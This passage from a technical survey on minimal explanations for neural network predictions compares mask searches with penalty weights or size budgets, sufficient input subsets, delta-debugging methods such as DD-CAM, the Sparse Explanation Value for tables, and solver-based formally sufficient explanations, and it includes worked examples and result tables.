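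They found that the score rises steadily with area up to the extremal mask for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. This result is weaker than it sounds because the check compares only pairs of areas smaller than a*. With the six default areas, an image whose extremal mask covers 5% or 10% passes automatically because there is no pair to compare.

### Is a budget just a penalty under another name?

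A fixed size can replace the penalty weight in one direction, because every solution of a penalised search is also the best answer for some size budget. Suppose a mask of size k minimises "loss plus λ times size". If another mask of size k or less had a lower loss, it would also have a lower total, which contradicts the assumption that the first mask minimises the total.

The reverse holds in general only if the loss and the size are both convex functions of the mask (and the problem meets a mild technical condition). Then each budget has a matching λ, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Neural networks aren't convex, and neither is the choice of whole words or pixels. Suppose the best sets of words from a beer review score as follows:

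| Words kept | Best score | Score minus λ × words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 − λ |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 2λ |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 3λ |

The two-word set beats the one-word set only if λ is below 0.1, and it beats the three-word set only if λ is above 0.3, so no λ selects it. As a user gradually increases λ, the explanation jumps from three words to one at λ = 0.2. Yet the two-word set is the best pair and the smallest set that reaches a score of 0.55. It is skipped because the third word adds more to the score than the second, as might happen if the words only made sense together. This can't happen in a linear model, where each further word adds at most as much as the previous one.

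With a fixed area, all explanations across a dataset have the same size, but some keep much more of the score than others. A fixed threshold guarantees a minimum score and lets the size vary, which suits a search for minimal explanations better because some predictions need more evidence than others. With a fixed λ, both the size and the score can vary.

### Letting the search find the weight

Some researchers working on text have kept the penalty but set its weight automatically. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) train a classifier together with a selector that passes only some of the words to it. The user sets a target, such as 10% of the words, and training raises the weight when the selector keeps too many words and lowers it when it keeps too few.

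*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) applies the same technique to an already trained model but constrains fidelity instead of size. Its masks keep as few words as possible while the model's output probabilities stay within a set distance of the originals. This is closer to the definition of a minimum set, although a limit on the distance between probability distributions is harder to picture than a limit of 10% of the words.

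Adjusting the penalty weight automatically still can't produce a two-word selection in the beer example. The weight would stay near 0.2 while the selection switched between one word and three. A target for the average number of words over many reviews is easier to meet, because some reviews can get more words and others fewer.

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) instead expresses the scores in bits. It adds noise to a network's internal feature maps and measures how much information each region must let through to preserve the prediction. Bits have a clear meaning, but the user still has to weigh them against the classification loss, and a Gaussian filter still smooths the noise pattern.

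Unlike extremal perturbations, *Extremal Contours* (2025) returns to a penalty weight on the mask's area. Its mask is the inside of a single closed curve around a centre point, so smoothness is built into the shape. The paper interprets the penalty weight, λ, as an exchange rate. At the best mask, one more unit of area would lower the rest of the loss by about λ. Someone still has to decide how much reduction in loss justifies an extra unit of area. A single curve also can't mark two separate objects without including the space between them.

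### Trying every size at once

Singh and Namboodiri (2024), in *Saliency as a Schedule*, point out that extremal perturbations still require tuning the area to the dataset. Their own search scores a sequence of masks between the empty mask and the full one, as an ablation path does, and has no target area or size penalty.

The search adjusts a single map of priorities, m̃. Subtracting a cutoff tₖ from every value and applying a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, gives one mask:

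$$m_k=\sigma(\tilde m-t_k)$$

A separate calculation finds the cutoffs that space the masks evenly in size. With 20 masks, the sizes are 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. The loss adds up the class scores over all of them:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_k f_c(\text{keep } m_k)+\sum_k f_c(\text{remove } m_k)$$

A pixel with high priority is in nearly every mask, so the search does best by giving the highest priorities to the pixels that raise the score most. The search can no longer reach the useless solution of keeping the whole image, because the full mask is only one of the 20.

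On small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method beat guided backpropagation, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM on 15 of 18 measures. For example, on CIFAR-100 with a VGG16 network, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.526, compared with 0.391 for guided backpropagation, the second-best method. But the method's loss is very close to what insertion and deletion measure, and none of the other four methods searches for a mask.

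Several choices remain. Singh and Namboodiri smooth the priorities with a Gaussian filter because they expect adversarial masks without it. They count all 20 sizes equally, and giving more weight to the small masks could change the order of the pixels. Each mask also has to contain all the smaller ones, which rules out some correct answers. Two words can have little effect separately but a strong effect together, so the best pair needn't include the best single word. Fong and colleagues' method allows for this because it searches for the mask of each area independently.

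More importantly for minimality, the result is a ranking of pixels with no cutoff, so a reader who wants a small explanation has to choose a size or threshold afterwards.

### A budget for thin structures

A mask made of discs suits compact objects, but some evidence is long and thin. Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease that can blind premature infants, and doctors judge its severity by how wide and twisted the blood vessels of the retina are. Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *SSplain*, explain a classifier of such images, in which the vessels stand out against a black background. They found that extremal perturbations broke the vessels into disconnected pieces. Their own search solves

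$$\min_M\;\ell\big(f(X\odot M),y\big)+\lambda\,TV(M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert M\rVert_0\le\alpha,\;\;0\le M\le1$$

where X ⊙ M multiplies each pixel by its mask value, ℓ is the classification loss for label y, and ‖M‖₀ is the number of non-zero mask values. Sparsity is therefore a hard limit, while smoothness is still a penalty with a weight.

Gradient descent can't enforce a limit on the number of nonzero mask values, because that number doesn't change gradually. Sunger and colleagues therefore use three copies of the mask. Gradient descent improves the first copy's loss and smoothness. The second copy keeps its α highest values and sets the rest to zero, and the third clips its values to between 0 and 1. Each round then pulls the copies towards one another, and another setting, ρ, controls how strongly. The published algorithm returns the first copy, so the final mask meets the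 limit only as closely as the copies match.

On 100 test images, the method beat nine others on insertion, deletion and how well connected the highlighted vessels were. Its top pixels also matched the wide and twisted vessels better, although the objective doesn't include width or twisting. The constraints are not the only reason for these results. The method can mark only vessel pixels, whereas most of its competitors can also assign attribution to the black background. The search also starts from a mask that copies the brightness of the image. When Sunger and colleagues started from a mask of ones, the results were worse on every measure, even with 400 rounds instead of 50.

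The choice of α is most relevant to minimality. The supplementary material compares limits of 75, 50, 25, 12.5 and 10% of the non-zero pixels, and performance drops when the limit is below 50%. The paper therefore uses 50%, which is a large explanation because it includes half of all the vessels. But the drop doesn't prove that the classifier needs so many pixels. The insertion and deletion metrics require an order for all the pixels, and a map that is 90% zeros leaves most of that order undecided, which may explain part of the drop. The paper's figures show only the top 5%.

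The smoothness weight also needed tuning. It was 0.00001 for the retinal images, 0.001 for MNIST and 0.0001 for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. The hard limit on size therefore didn't remove the need to choose a different penalty weight for each dataset.

### Letting data choose the penalty

Another family of methods can set its penalty from data. These methods fit a surrogate, a linear model that predicts how the original model responds when parts of the input are missing or altered. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution scores.

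LIME's users can set the number of features, K, instead of a penalty weight. LIME then adjusts an L1 penalty until K features remain, and refits their coefficients without the penalty. Kernel SHAP, the sampling method in the SHAP software, long had an automatic setting that chose the L1 penalty by the Akaike information criterion, a standard formula that favours a close fit but penalises each extra coefficient. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies an L1-penalised surrogate to language models. It removes random sentences from the documents given to the model, records how likely the model's original answer still is, and fits a score to each sentence.

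Luo, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, explain what a penalty does in such a regression. They run the model on n copies of an image, each with random noise added, and record how the output changes. They then choose the coefficient map with the lowest total variation (TV) that fits these records to within a tolerance L. In their theory, L should be just large enough that the true coefficients, the ones an unlimited number of runs would give, fall within the tolerance with high probability. L shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

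In Luo and colleagues' method, smoothing compensates for having too few runs and approaches a right answer, unlike penalty weights in a mask search. They found the theoretical tolerance too cautious in practice and used 0.1 or 0.3 times the smallest tolerance that would make the map blank. They also note that a solver can compute the maps for every tolerance together, which would let readers see how much the choice matters.

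They tested the maps on 500 ImageNet pictures by hiding the highest-scoring pixels until the classifier changed its answer. These are the average percentages of the image they had to hide, so lower is better:

| Method | Black | Mean colour | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, no TV | 6.2 | 11.8 | 6.9 |
| Luo and colleagues, with TV | 5.6 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.9 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
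| LIME | 11.1 | 16.1 | 8.4 |

TV made their maps easier to read but hardly changed how many pixels they had to hide. The differences between the first two rows are about the size of the standard errors. The choice of replacement for the hidden pixels mattered more, since it determined whether their method or Kernel SHAP came first.

Surrogates also allow a more direct way to choose the penalty weight. A user can hold out some of the masked inputs, fit a surrogate to the rest at each of several penalty weights, and keep the weight whose surrogate best predicts the model's outputs on the held-out inputs. Comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's actual outputs gives a validation loss, which a mask search lacks.

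But the weight that predicts best may not give the explanation a reader wants. Suppose a context has ten sentences, two with effects of 2 and 1 and eight with effects of 0.1 each. With few runs, each estimate might have a typical error of 0.3. Including the eight small effects then adds more error than leaving them out, so validation favours an explanation with two sentences. With 100 times as many runs, the typical error falls to 0.03, and validation favours all ten, even though the model hasn't changed. Because validation favours sparser explanations when there is less data, a user who wants two sentences regardless of the number of runs has to set K to 2.

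Validation can't determine the definitional settings either. Suppose the model in the earlier beer review example outputs 1 if the input contains "wonderful" or all three of "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple", and 0 otherwise. If the masks keep each word half of the time, the best linear surrogate gives "wonderful" a coefficient of 0.875 and each fruit 0.125, a ratio of 7 to 1. If they keep each word 90% of the time, the coefficients are about 0.27 and 0.08, and the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Each surrogate is the best linear fit for its own masks, and validation on held-out inputs masked at the same rate would confirm that.

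## Can removing features one by one give a minimal explanation without a penalty?

Sufficient input subsets, the method that met Boggust and colleagues' minimality criterion, does not need a penalty weight or a size budget. It removes features one at a time until none are left, then restores just enough of them to reach the threshold τ.

### Removing and restoring

Carter and colleagues search in three steps:

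1. Run the model once for each remaining feature, with that feature replaced by its average value. Remove the feature whose loss leaves the highest output, and repeat until no features are left.
2. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the first sufficient set.
3. Remove that whole set from the input and repeat both steps on the rest. Stop when the remaining features no longer reach τ.

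In one beer review with a positive aroma prediction, this gave three separate sets.

Each set is 1-minimal because of how the first step chooses features. When only the set's members were left, the search tested the removal of each one and chose the removal that left the highest output. That output must have been below τ, or the second step would have stopped one feature earlier. Every other removal left the output at least as low, so removing any single feature from the set takes the output below τ. If the output simply rises with a weighted sum of the features, the first set is also a minimum set.

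The first step continues to the end because the output can fall below τ and then recover. In the earlier example of "good", "not" and "bad", a search that stopped at the first failure would keep all three words, although "good" alone is enough. A search that continues can find "good", but only if it removes "not" or "bad" first. If "not bad" scores highest of the three pairs, the search removes "good" first and still returns all three words.

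### The order of removal

Suppose a model outputs 1 if the input contains both *a* and *b*, or if it contains *c*, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of the three leaves the output at 1, so they tie for first removal. If the search removes *c* first, it returns {*a*, *b*}. If it removes *a* first, it can then remove *b*, and it returns {*c*}. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only {*c*} is a minimum set.

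Here the third step solves the problem, because the next round finds the other set. But the sets the search returns can't share features, so it can still miss one. If the rule is "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c* and *d*)" and the search removes *a* first, it returns {*b*, *c*, *d*}. Only *a* is left for the next round, and *a* alone doesn't satisfy the rule, so the search never finds {*a*, *b*}.

Ties also seem to affect real networks. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran the method on CIFAR-10 photographs. For a ResNet20, the last pixels removed were concentrated along the bottom edge of the images. They suspected ties, so they added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the network's outputs. The last pixels removed were then concentrated near the centre. The tie-breaking rule is therefore a numerical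 hyperparameter that can affect where an explanation appears.

### Making it fast enough for photographs

Finding one set among p features takes p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model, which is 307,720 for an MNIST digit and about 4 billion for a 299 by 299 photograph.

Carter and colleagues therefore developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. At each step, it computes one gradient with respect to the mask to estimate the effect of removing each pixel, then removes 100 pixels together. A photograph needs about 900 steps, and a batch of 32 photographs took one to two minutes on ten graphics cards.

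The resulting sets are still sufficient, because the method checks the model's output as it restores pixels. They may not be 1-minimal, since the gradient is only an estimate and the search no longer tests each removal. The method also restores pixels in batches of 100, which limits how small a set can be.

### Sets that mean nothing to people

With a threshold of 0.99, the average sufficient set on CIFAR-10 covered only 2.2 to 2.5% of the image, depending on the network, or about 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, with an Inception v3 network and a threshold of 0.9, the average was 9.1%. Many of these pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

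Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network relies on parts of the image with no meaningful content as strong evidence for a class. They asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images that showed only the 5% of pixels that the search removed last. The participants got 19.2% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing. With half the pixels left, they got 68.2% right.

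The networks did far better on the 5% images. These are the percentages that a ResNet18 classified correctly:

| Images | Trained on full images | Trained on images like those in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1 | 51.3 |

The average set size varied widely between ImageNet classes, from 1.1% of the image for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound", so no single area budget would suit both.

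The sizes also depend on how well a network's probabilities match its accuracy, so the same threshold sets a different standard for each network. Carter and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to improve this match and repeated the search at 0.99. The average set grew from 2.5 to 3.5% of the image for the ResNet18, and from 2.2 to 8.3% for a VGG16. But only 23 images reached 0.99 on the rescaled VGG16, down from 9,048, so its two averages describe very different groups of images.

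### Is the search or the network at fault?

The search used no penalty, so a badly chosen one can't explain these sets. It also left the colours of the kept pixels unchanged. Carter and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the networks and their training data, and that an explanation method biased towards what people expect would hide it. This is a serious objection to the TV penalty, which discourages scattered pixels even when the network relies on them.

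However, an on/off mask can still be adversarial. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels, and against the uniform background the kept pixels form a pattern that wasn't visible in the photograph. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% images with 94.8% accuracy, but other networks were less accurate on them. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% correctly. Carter and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on different evidence, but each network might instead respond in its own way to images unlike any it was trained on.

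Their main argument that the pixels contain real evidence is that new networks could learn from them. There is a problem with this test. The search chose the pixels that best supported the first network's prediction, and it did so for the test images too. The choice of pixels could therefore reveal that prediction to the new network. The accuracies suggest that it did:

| Network that selected the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
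|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Accuracy depends on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. A ResNet20 trained on full images reaches 92.5%, but one trained on 5% of the pixels, selected by a ResNet18, reaches 94.9%. The full images contain all of those pixels, so the extra accuracy presumably comes from the selection.

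Random pixels can't reveal a prediction in this way, so they provide better evidence. Training on a random 5% of pixels gave 51.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels and 77.2% for full images. Scattered pixels clearly contain a lot of information about the class, but this doesn't establish that the original network was using it.

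The sets therefore accurately show how the network responds to masked images, but they are weaker evidence of why it classified the original photograph as it did. A soundness test, checking whether the same search also finds small sets for wrong classes, would help to distinguish reasons for the original classification from responses to masking.

### Inputs the model has never seen

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example of why unfamiliar inputs matter. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its prediction for one word, a user replaces the word with a placeholder and records how the output changes. The classifier never saw the placeholder in training, so its output for the placeholder depends largely on its design and random starting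 weights. The explanation then depends on the design and starting weights too, although readers expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

To fix this, they add a copy of each training example with most of its words hidden. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six text datasets and made the models much more robust to hidden words.

They then measured how far the model's probability for its original prediction fell when only selected words remained, averaged over keeping 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. A negative value means that the model was more confident without the other words. On SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the words chosen by their best search gave an average fall of −1.7 points on ordinary models and 14.2 points on models trained with some words hidden. Much of the apparent sufficiency of small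 sets on SNLI therefore came from how the models reacted to unfamiliar inputs.

The other four datasets in their main comparison don't show this effect: the same search's scores stayed below zero on all of them after the new training, and improved on two. SNLI texts average 25 words, so keeping 5% leaves one or two words. The other datasets have much longer documents, plus a question or claim that the search never hides, so their masked inputs may be less strange. In any case, we can't learn how the ordinary model works from an explanation of the retrained one.

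### Searching at a fixed size

Hase and colleagues also tested whether a search needs gradients. Their Parallel Local Search starts from ten random selections of the required number of words. At each step, it swaps a selected word for a hidden one and keeps the change only if the score improves. The search needs no sparsity penalty because swapping leaves the number of selected words unchanged.

They compared it with Gradient Search, a version of Fong and Vedaldi's approach adapted to on/off masks. This has a penalty for missing a target size, and the supplement to their paper lists the penalty weight, the target and the learning rate among the values they tuned. Random search, the simplest alternative, scores random selections and keeps the best. The table gives the fall in probability on ordinary models, in percentage points, so lower is better:

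| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient Search | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | 43.8 | 17.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | 20.8 | 5.1 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | 1.2 | −10.6 | −17.1 | −20.8 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | 9.7 | 0.7 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | 13.2 | −0.1 | −7.4 | −10.2 |

Random search, which tries feature selections directly, beat the penalised gradient method on every dataset. On these tasks, the penalty weight was needed only because the method used gradient descent.

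The comparison favours search, because the search methods optimised the same score that the test measured. They also had 1,000 runs of the model for each of the four sizes, whereas LIME had to use one ranking for all of them. When Hase and colleagues cut this to 250 runs per size, search still beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and lost in 8.

They also took the 500 shortest examples from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and checked every possible selection. Parallel Local Search and random search both matched the best possible average score, which suggests that very short texts are an easy test. Random search is much less likely to succeed on a photograph with 50,176 pixels.

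### Removing many units at once

Software engineers have a faster way to shrink a large set. When a long input crashes a program, they use delta debugging to find a small part that still causes the crash. The original algorithm, described in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, splits the input into pieces and looks for one that causes the crash by itself, or one that it can discard without stopping the crash. If it finds neither, it tries smaller pieces. The result is 1-minimal, and the search needs at most n² + 3n tests for n parts, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022).

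The same procedure works when the outcome to preserve is a model's prediction, as in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020). In an example from *WheaCha* (2021), which explains models that process program code, the first step alone reduces 19 tokens to 10.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, February 2026) applies delta debugging to image classifiers. It removes internal units of the network, rather than pixels, by setting them to zero. In a convolutional network these units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and in a vision transformer they are 196 patch tokens, the vectors that represent small squares of the image.

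Suppose there are eight units and the prediction needs only units 2 and 4. The search first discards units 5 to 8 together, because the prediction holds without them. It can't discard either half of the remaining four, so it tests those units one at a time, discarding 1 and 3 and keeping 2 and 4.

The search accepts a removal if the network's top class stays the same, so the user has no confidence threshold to choose. This criterion is still a choice of definition, and it is often lenient because the effective threshold is the score of the strongest rival class. If a removal lowers the top class's score from 0.95 to 0.34 and two other classes have 0.33 each, the search still accepts it.

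The number of tests grows roughly as M log M for M units in favourable cases and as M² in the worst case. Each test runs only the last part of the network. A map took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds to compute on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 seconds for Grad-CAM.

### A shortcut that can miss the minimum

Some networks average each feature map and add up the averages with fixed weights. For these, Khadka and colleagues test each unit once, in sequence, without restarting after a removal. They argue that one pass is enough for 1-minimality because the units contribute independently.

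A single pass that removes features one by one doesn't always give a minimal explanation. Suppose three units contribute +2, +2 and −3, and the decision is "yes" if their sum is above 0. The full sum is 1. Removing the first unit would leave −1, so the pass keeps it, and it keeps the second for the same reason. It then removes the third, which leaves a sum of 4. Either +2 unit would now be enough alone, but the pass is over, so the result contains both.

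The contributions are independent, but the decision depends on their sum. One pass is enough if no contribution is negative, because further removals can then only make the remaining units more necessary. Negative contributions are likely when there are many classes, since a feature map for fur might favour "dog" over "car" but "cat" over "dog".

Repeating the pass until it removes no more features would restore the guarantee. With only two classes, adding the largest contributions first would find a minimum set without a search.

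### What DD-CAM's results establish

Khadka and colleagues turn the selected units into a saliency map by weighting each one by its effect on the class score and enlarging the result to the size of the image. They compared DD-CAM with seven related methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks, three of which used the shortcut. DD-CAM did best in 15 of 18 comparisons when results were averaged within three groups of networks.

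DD-CAM's maps aren't much more compact than those of rival methods, though. For the networks that used the shortcut, the average brightness of the map, one measure of compactness (lower is more compact), was 0.214 for DD-CAM and 0.252 for Grad-CAM. A small set of feature maps can still cover a large part of the image, because each map extends over the whole picture. Patch tokens have a similar problem, since by the last block of a transformer each one has mixed in information from other patches. The 1-minimality guarantee applies to units inside the network, not to the number of pixels the finished map highlights.

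On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM matched the boxes radiologists drew better than the other methods did. Its overlap with the boxes (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the next-best method and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. Its precision was 0.307, so on average about 69% of the area it highlighted lay outside the box.

### Tables with a few features

An exact search is practical when a model has only a few features. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) introduces the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) for models that classify rows of a table, such as loan applications. The baseline is a reference point at the centre of the cases that the model classifies as negative. For a case with a positive prediction, there are two versions:

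- SEV⁺ starts from the reference and counts the fewest values to copy from the case before the prediction becomes positive. This is the size of a minimum set.
- SEV⁻ starts from the case and counts the fewest values to reset to the reference before the prediction becomes negative.

The search tries each feature on its own, then every pair, and so on. With 20 features, covering all sets of up to three takes at most 1,350 tests, but a 224 by 224 image has over a billion pairs of pixels.

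Most explanations were very short. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the average SEV⁺ was between 1.00 and 1.10 for four standard types of model, and the average SEV⁻ was between 1.29 and 1.74. These models had not been trained to have short explanations.

The reference point may be partly responsible. For a linear model with p features, the paper proves that the volume of inputs with an SEV⁺ of k, for any k of at least 2, is

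$$V_k=c_k\prod_{j=1}^{p}\left|\frac{g^{\text{ref}}}{\beta_j}\right|$$

where g^ref is the model's raw score at the reference, β_j is the coefficient of feature j, and c_k doesn't depend on the coefficients. If the reference moves halfway to the decision boundary, g^ref halves. With 20 features, the volume then shrinks by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. An SEV⁺ of 1 can therefore mean that one feature is very strong, or only that the reference was already close to a positive prediction.

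Whether an explanation exists can also depend on which features it may use. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, excluding age and sex left 34% of cases with no explanation, because resetting all the other features didn't change the prediction.

The paper also adds SEV to a model's training loss. On an income dataset, this lowered the average SEV⁺ of logistic regression from 2.30 to 1.00 without setting any coefficients to zero. The explanation still has no penalty weight, but the developer has to choose one for training.

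### The settings that remain

None of the searches in this table has a weight that trades size against fidelity:

| Method | Definitional settings | Numerical settings | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | Threshold, replacement value | Tie-breaking rule | 1-minimal |
| Batched Gradient SIS | Threshold, replacement value | Pixels removed per step | Sufficient |
| DD-CAM | Layer, zero as replacement, unchanged top class | Order and grouping of units, method of enlarging the map | 1-minimal set of units, except with the shortcut |
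| Parallel Local Search | Number of words, way of hiding words | Number of runs, budget, random seed | Chosen size only |
| Sparse Explanation Value | Reference point, decision threshold, features allowed to change | Maximum set size searched | Minimum set for SEV⁺, if the search finishes |

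## Can a proof of minimality do away with hyperparameters?

Most of these searches test a set of features by replacing everything else with one choice of values, such as an average, zero or a reference point. A set that passes with one replacement can fail with another. Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, apply a stricter test in which the prediction has to hold for every possible replacement.

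### Testing every completion

Write x for the input and f(x) for the model's predicted class. A set S is formally sufficient if

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every input }x'\text{ with }x'_S=x_S$$

In other words, fixing the features in S determines the class, whatever values the other features take. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) calls S an abductive explanation if no smaller subset of S has this property. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses the term "sufficient reason" for Boolean classifiers, whose features are each true or false.

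For example, suppose a rule outputs "yes" if a = 1, unless b = 1 and c = 0, and the input is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. With a baseline of 0, {a} is sufficient, because the rule still outputs "yes" when b and c are both 0. But that is only one of four ways to complete the input:

| b | c | Output when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |

The third row shows that {a} isn't formally sufficient. Fixing b at 0 or c at 1 rules that row out, so {a, b} and {a, c} are both sufficient. They are also subset-minimal, since {b} or {c} alone would allow a to be 0.

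This definition has no baseline and no penalty weight. A mask search can return an adversarial mask because it can succeed by finding a single altered image that happens to get the wanted output. Under this definition, a single altered image that gets a different output is enough to reject a set. Strange patterns therefore count against a small set, and the search needs no smoothness penalty to exclude them.

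### Removing features with a solver

Even if each MNIST pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to check. Ignatiev and colleagues instead translate the network into constraints and use a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist.

For a ReLU unit with total input t and output y, the constraints require y − s = t, with y and s both at least 0, and a yes/no variable forces one of them to be 0. If t is 3, then y is 3 and s is 0, and if t is −2, then y is 0 and s is 2. In the worst case, the solver has to consider every combination of units being on or off, about a million for 20 units. Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

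The search for an explanation starts with all the features fixed and goes through them one at a time. It frees a feature and runs the solver to look for values of the free features that change the class. If there are none, the feature stays free; otherwise, the search fixes it again. An input with n features takes n runs of the solver.

In the example, freeing a allows the output "no", so a has to stay fixed. Freeing b does not allow a "no" while c is fixed at 1. Freeing c as well would allow the "no" in the third row, so the search returns {a, c}. If it had tested c before b, it would have returned {a, b}.

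### Why one pass is enough

Formal sufficiency is monotone, which means that adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. If S is a subset of T, every completion that matches the input on T also matches it on S. So if the model assigns the input's class to every completion that matches on S, it also does so for every completion that matches on T.

Let R be the set that the search returns, and suppose that a proper subset Q of R is sufficient. Choose a feature i in R but not in Q. When the search tested i, the set C of features still fixed contained R, and the solver found that C without i was insufficient. But C without i contains Q, so by monotonicity it must be sufficient. This is a contradiction, so no such Q exists and R is subset-minimal.

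The searches in the previous section had no such guarantee, because hiding words isn't monotone. In the earlier example of "good", "not" and "bad", "good" alone was enough for the prediction, but adding "not" reversed it. Under the formal definition, "good" alone is insufficient because "not" could fill one of the gaps.

### Finding the smallest set

A minimum set is much harder to find. Computing one is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ have the form "is there a set such that, for every completion, the predicted class stays the same?" Even with a fast solver for the "every completion" part, there would be up to 2ⁿ candidate sets to search.

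Ignatiev and colleagues use each failed candidate to rule out others. Every sufficient set must include at least one of the features that a counterexample changes, or the same counterexample would still be possible. The next candidate is therefore the smallest set that includes at least one changed feature from each counterexample so far. A candidate that passes is a minimum set, because every sufficient set must meet the same requirement and so cannot be smaller.

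In the example, the search starts with the empty set. Suppose the solver finds a counterexample that changes only a. The next candidate is {a}, and its counterexample changes b and c. The candidate after that could be {a, b}, which passes.

They tested both searches on 12 tables with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The search for minimum sets finished within the time limit on nine of the tables. On those nine, the average subset-minimal set contained about 58% of the features and the average minimum set about 53%, so the extra computation made little difference to the size. For MNIST digits, the search didn't find any minimum sets within an hour.

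### Sizes and run times

Later methods usually limit how far each free pixel can move from its original value. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses the same one-by-one removal but allows each free pixel to change by at most ε. The proof of subset-minimality still works because limiting the completions doesn't affect monotonicity. *VeriX* also replaces the general solver with a neural-network verifier, a program designed to prove that no allowed change to the input alters the prediction.

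The current limits are clearest in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), which covers networks with up to 230,000 ReLU units. These are average results for finding subset-minimal sets, or for attempting to:

| Work | Network and images | Allowed change | Pixels kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 15 or 20 hidden units, two MNIST digits | Any | 501 of 784 | 53 seconds |
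| Wu and colleagues | Small network, MNIST | 5% | 181 of 784 | 3 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Small network, traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 | 14 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | 20 hidden units, MNIST | 10% | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 hidden units, MNIST | 25% | 452 of 784 | 4 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 hidden units, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 731 of 1,024 | 7 hours |

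The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the networks and allowed changes differ. The last two rows are averages over only three images each, and De Palma and colleagues took those networks from earlier work on training for provable robustness. Even so, in these standard searches the verifier ran out of time on every pixel kept, without finding a counterexample for any of them. The sets are sufficient, but nobody knows how many of their pixels are necessary.

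Two recent methods reduce the computation time. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose outputs are ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs. If the predicted class wins even at the unfavourable ends of the ranges, the set is sufficient for the original network too. If it doesn't, they run the counterexample through the original network. If the counterexample fails there, it was produced by the merging, so they split some of the merged neurons and try again. This reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on traffic signs.

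*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels together. It computes a linear bound on how much each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival. Suppose the lead is 5 and four pixels could reduce it by at most 1, 1, 2 and 3. The first three can reduce it by at most 4 in total, so the method can free all three without testing them separately. Freeing the fourth would raise the total to 7, which is more than the lead, so the bound would no longer guarantee the prediction.

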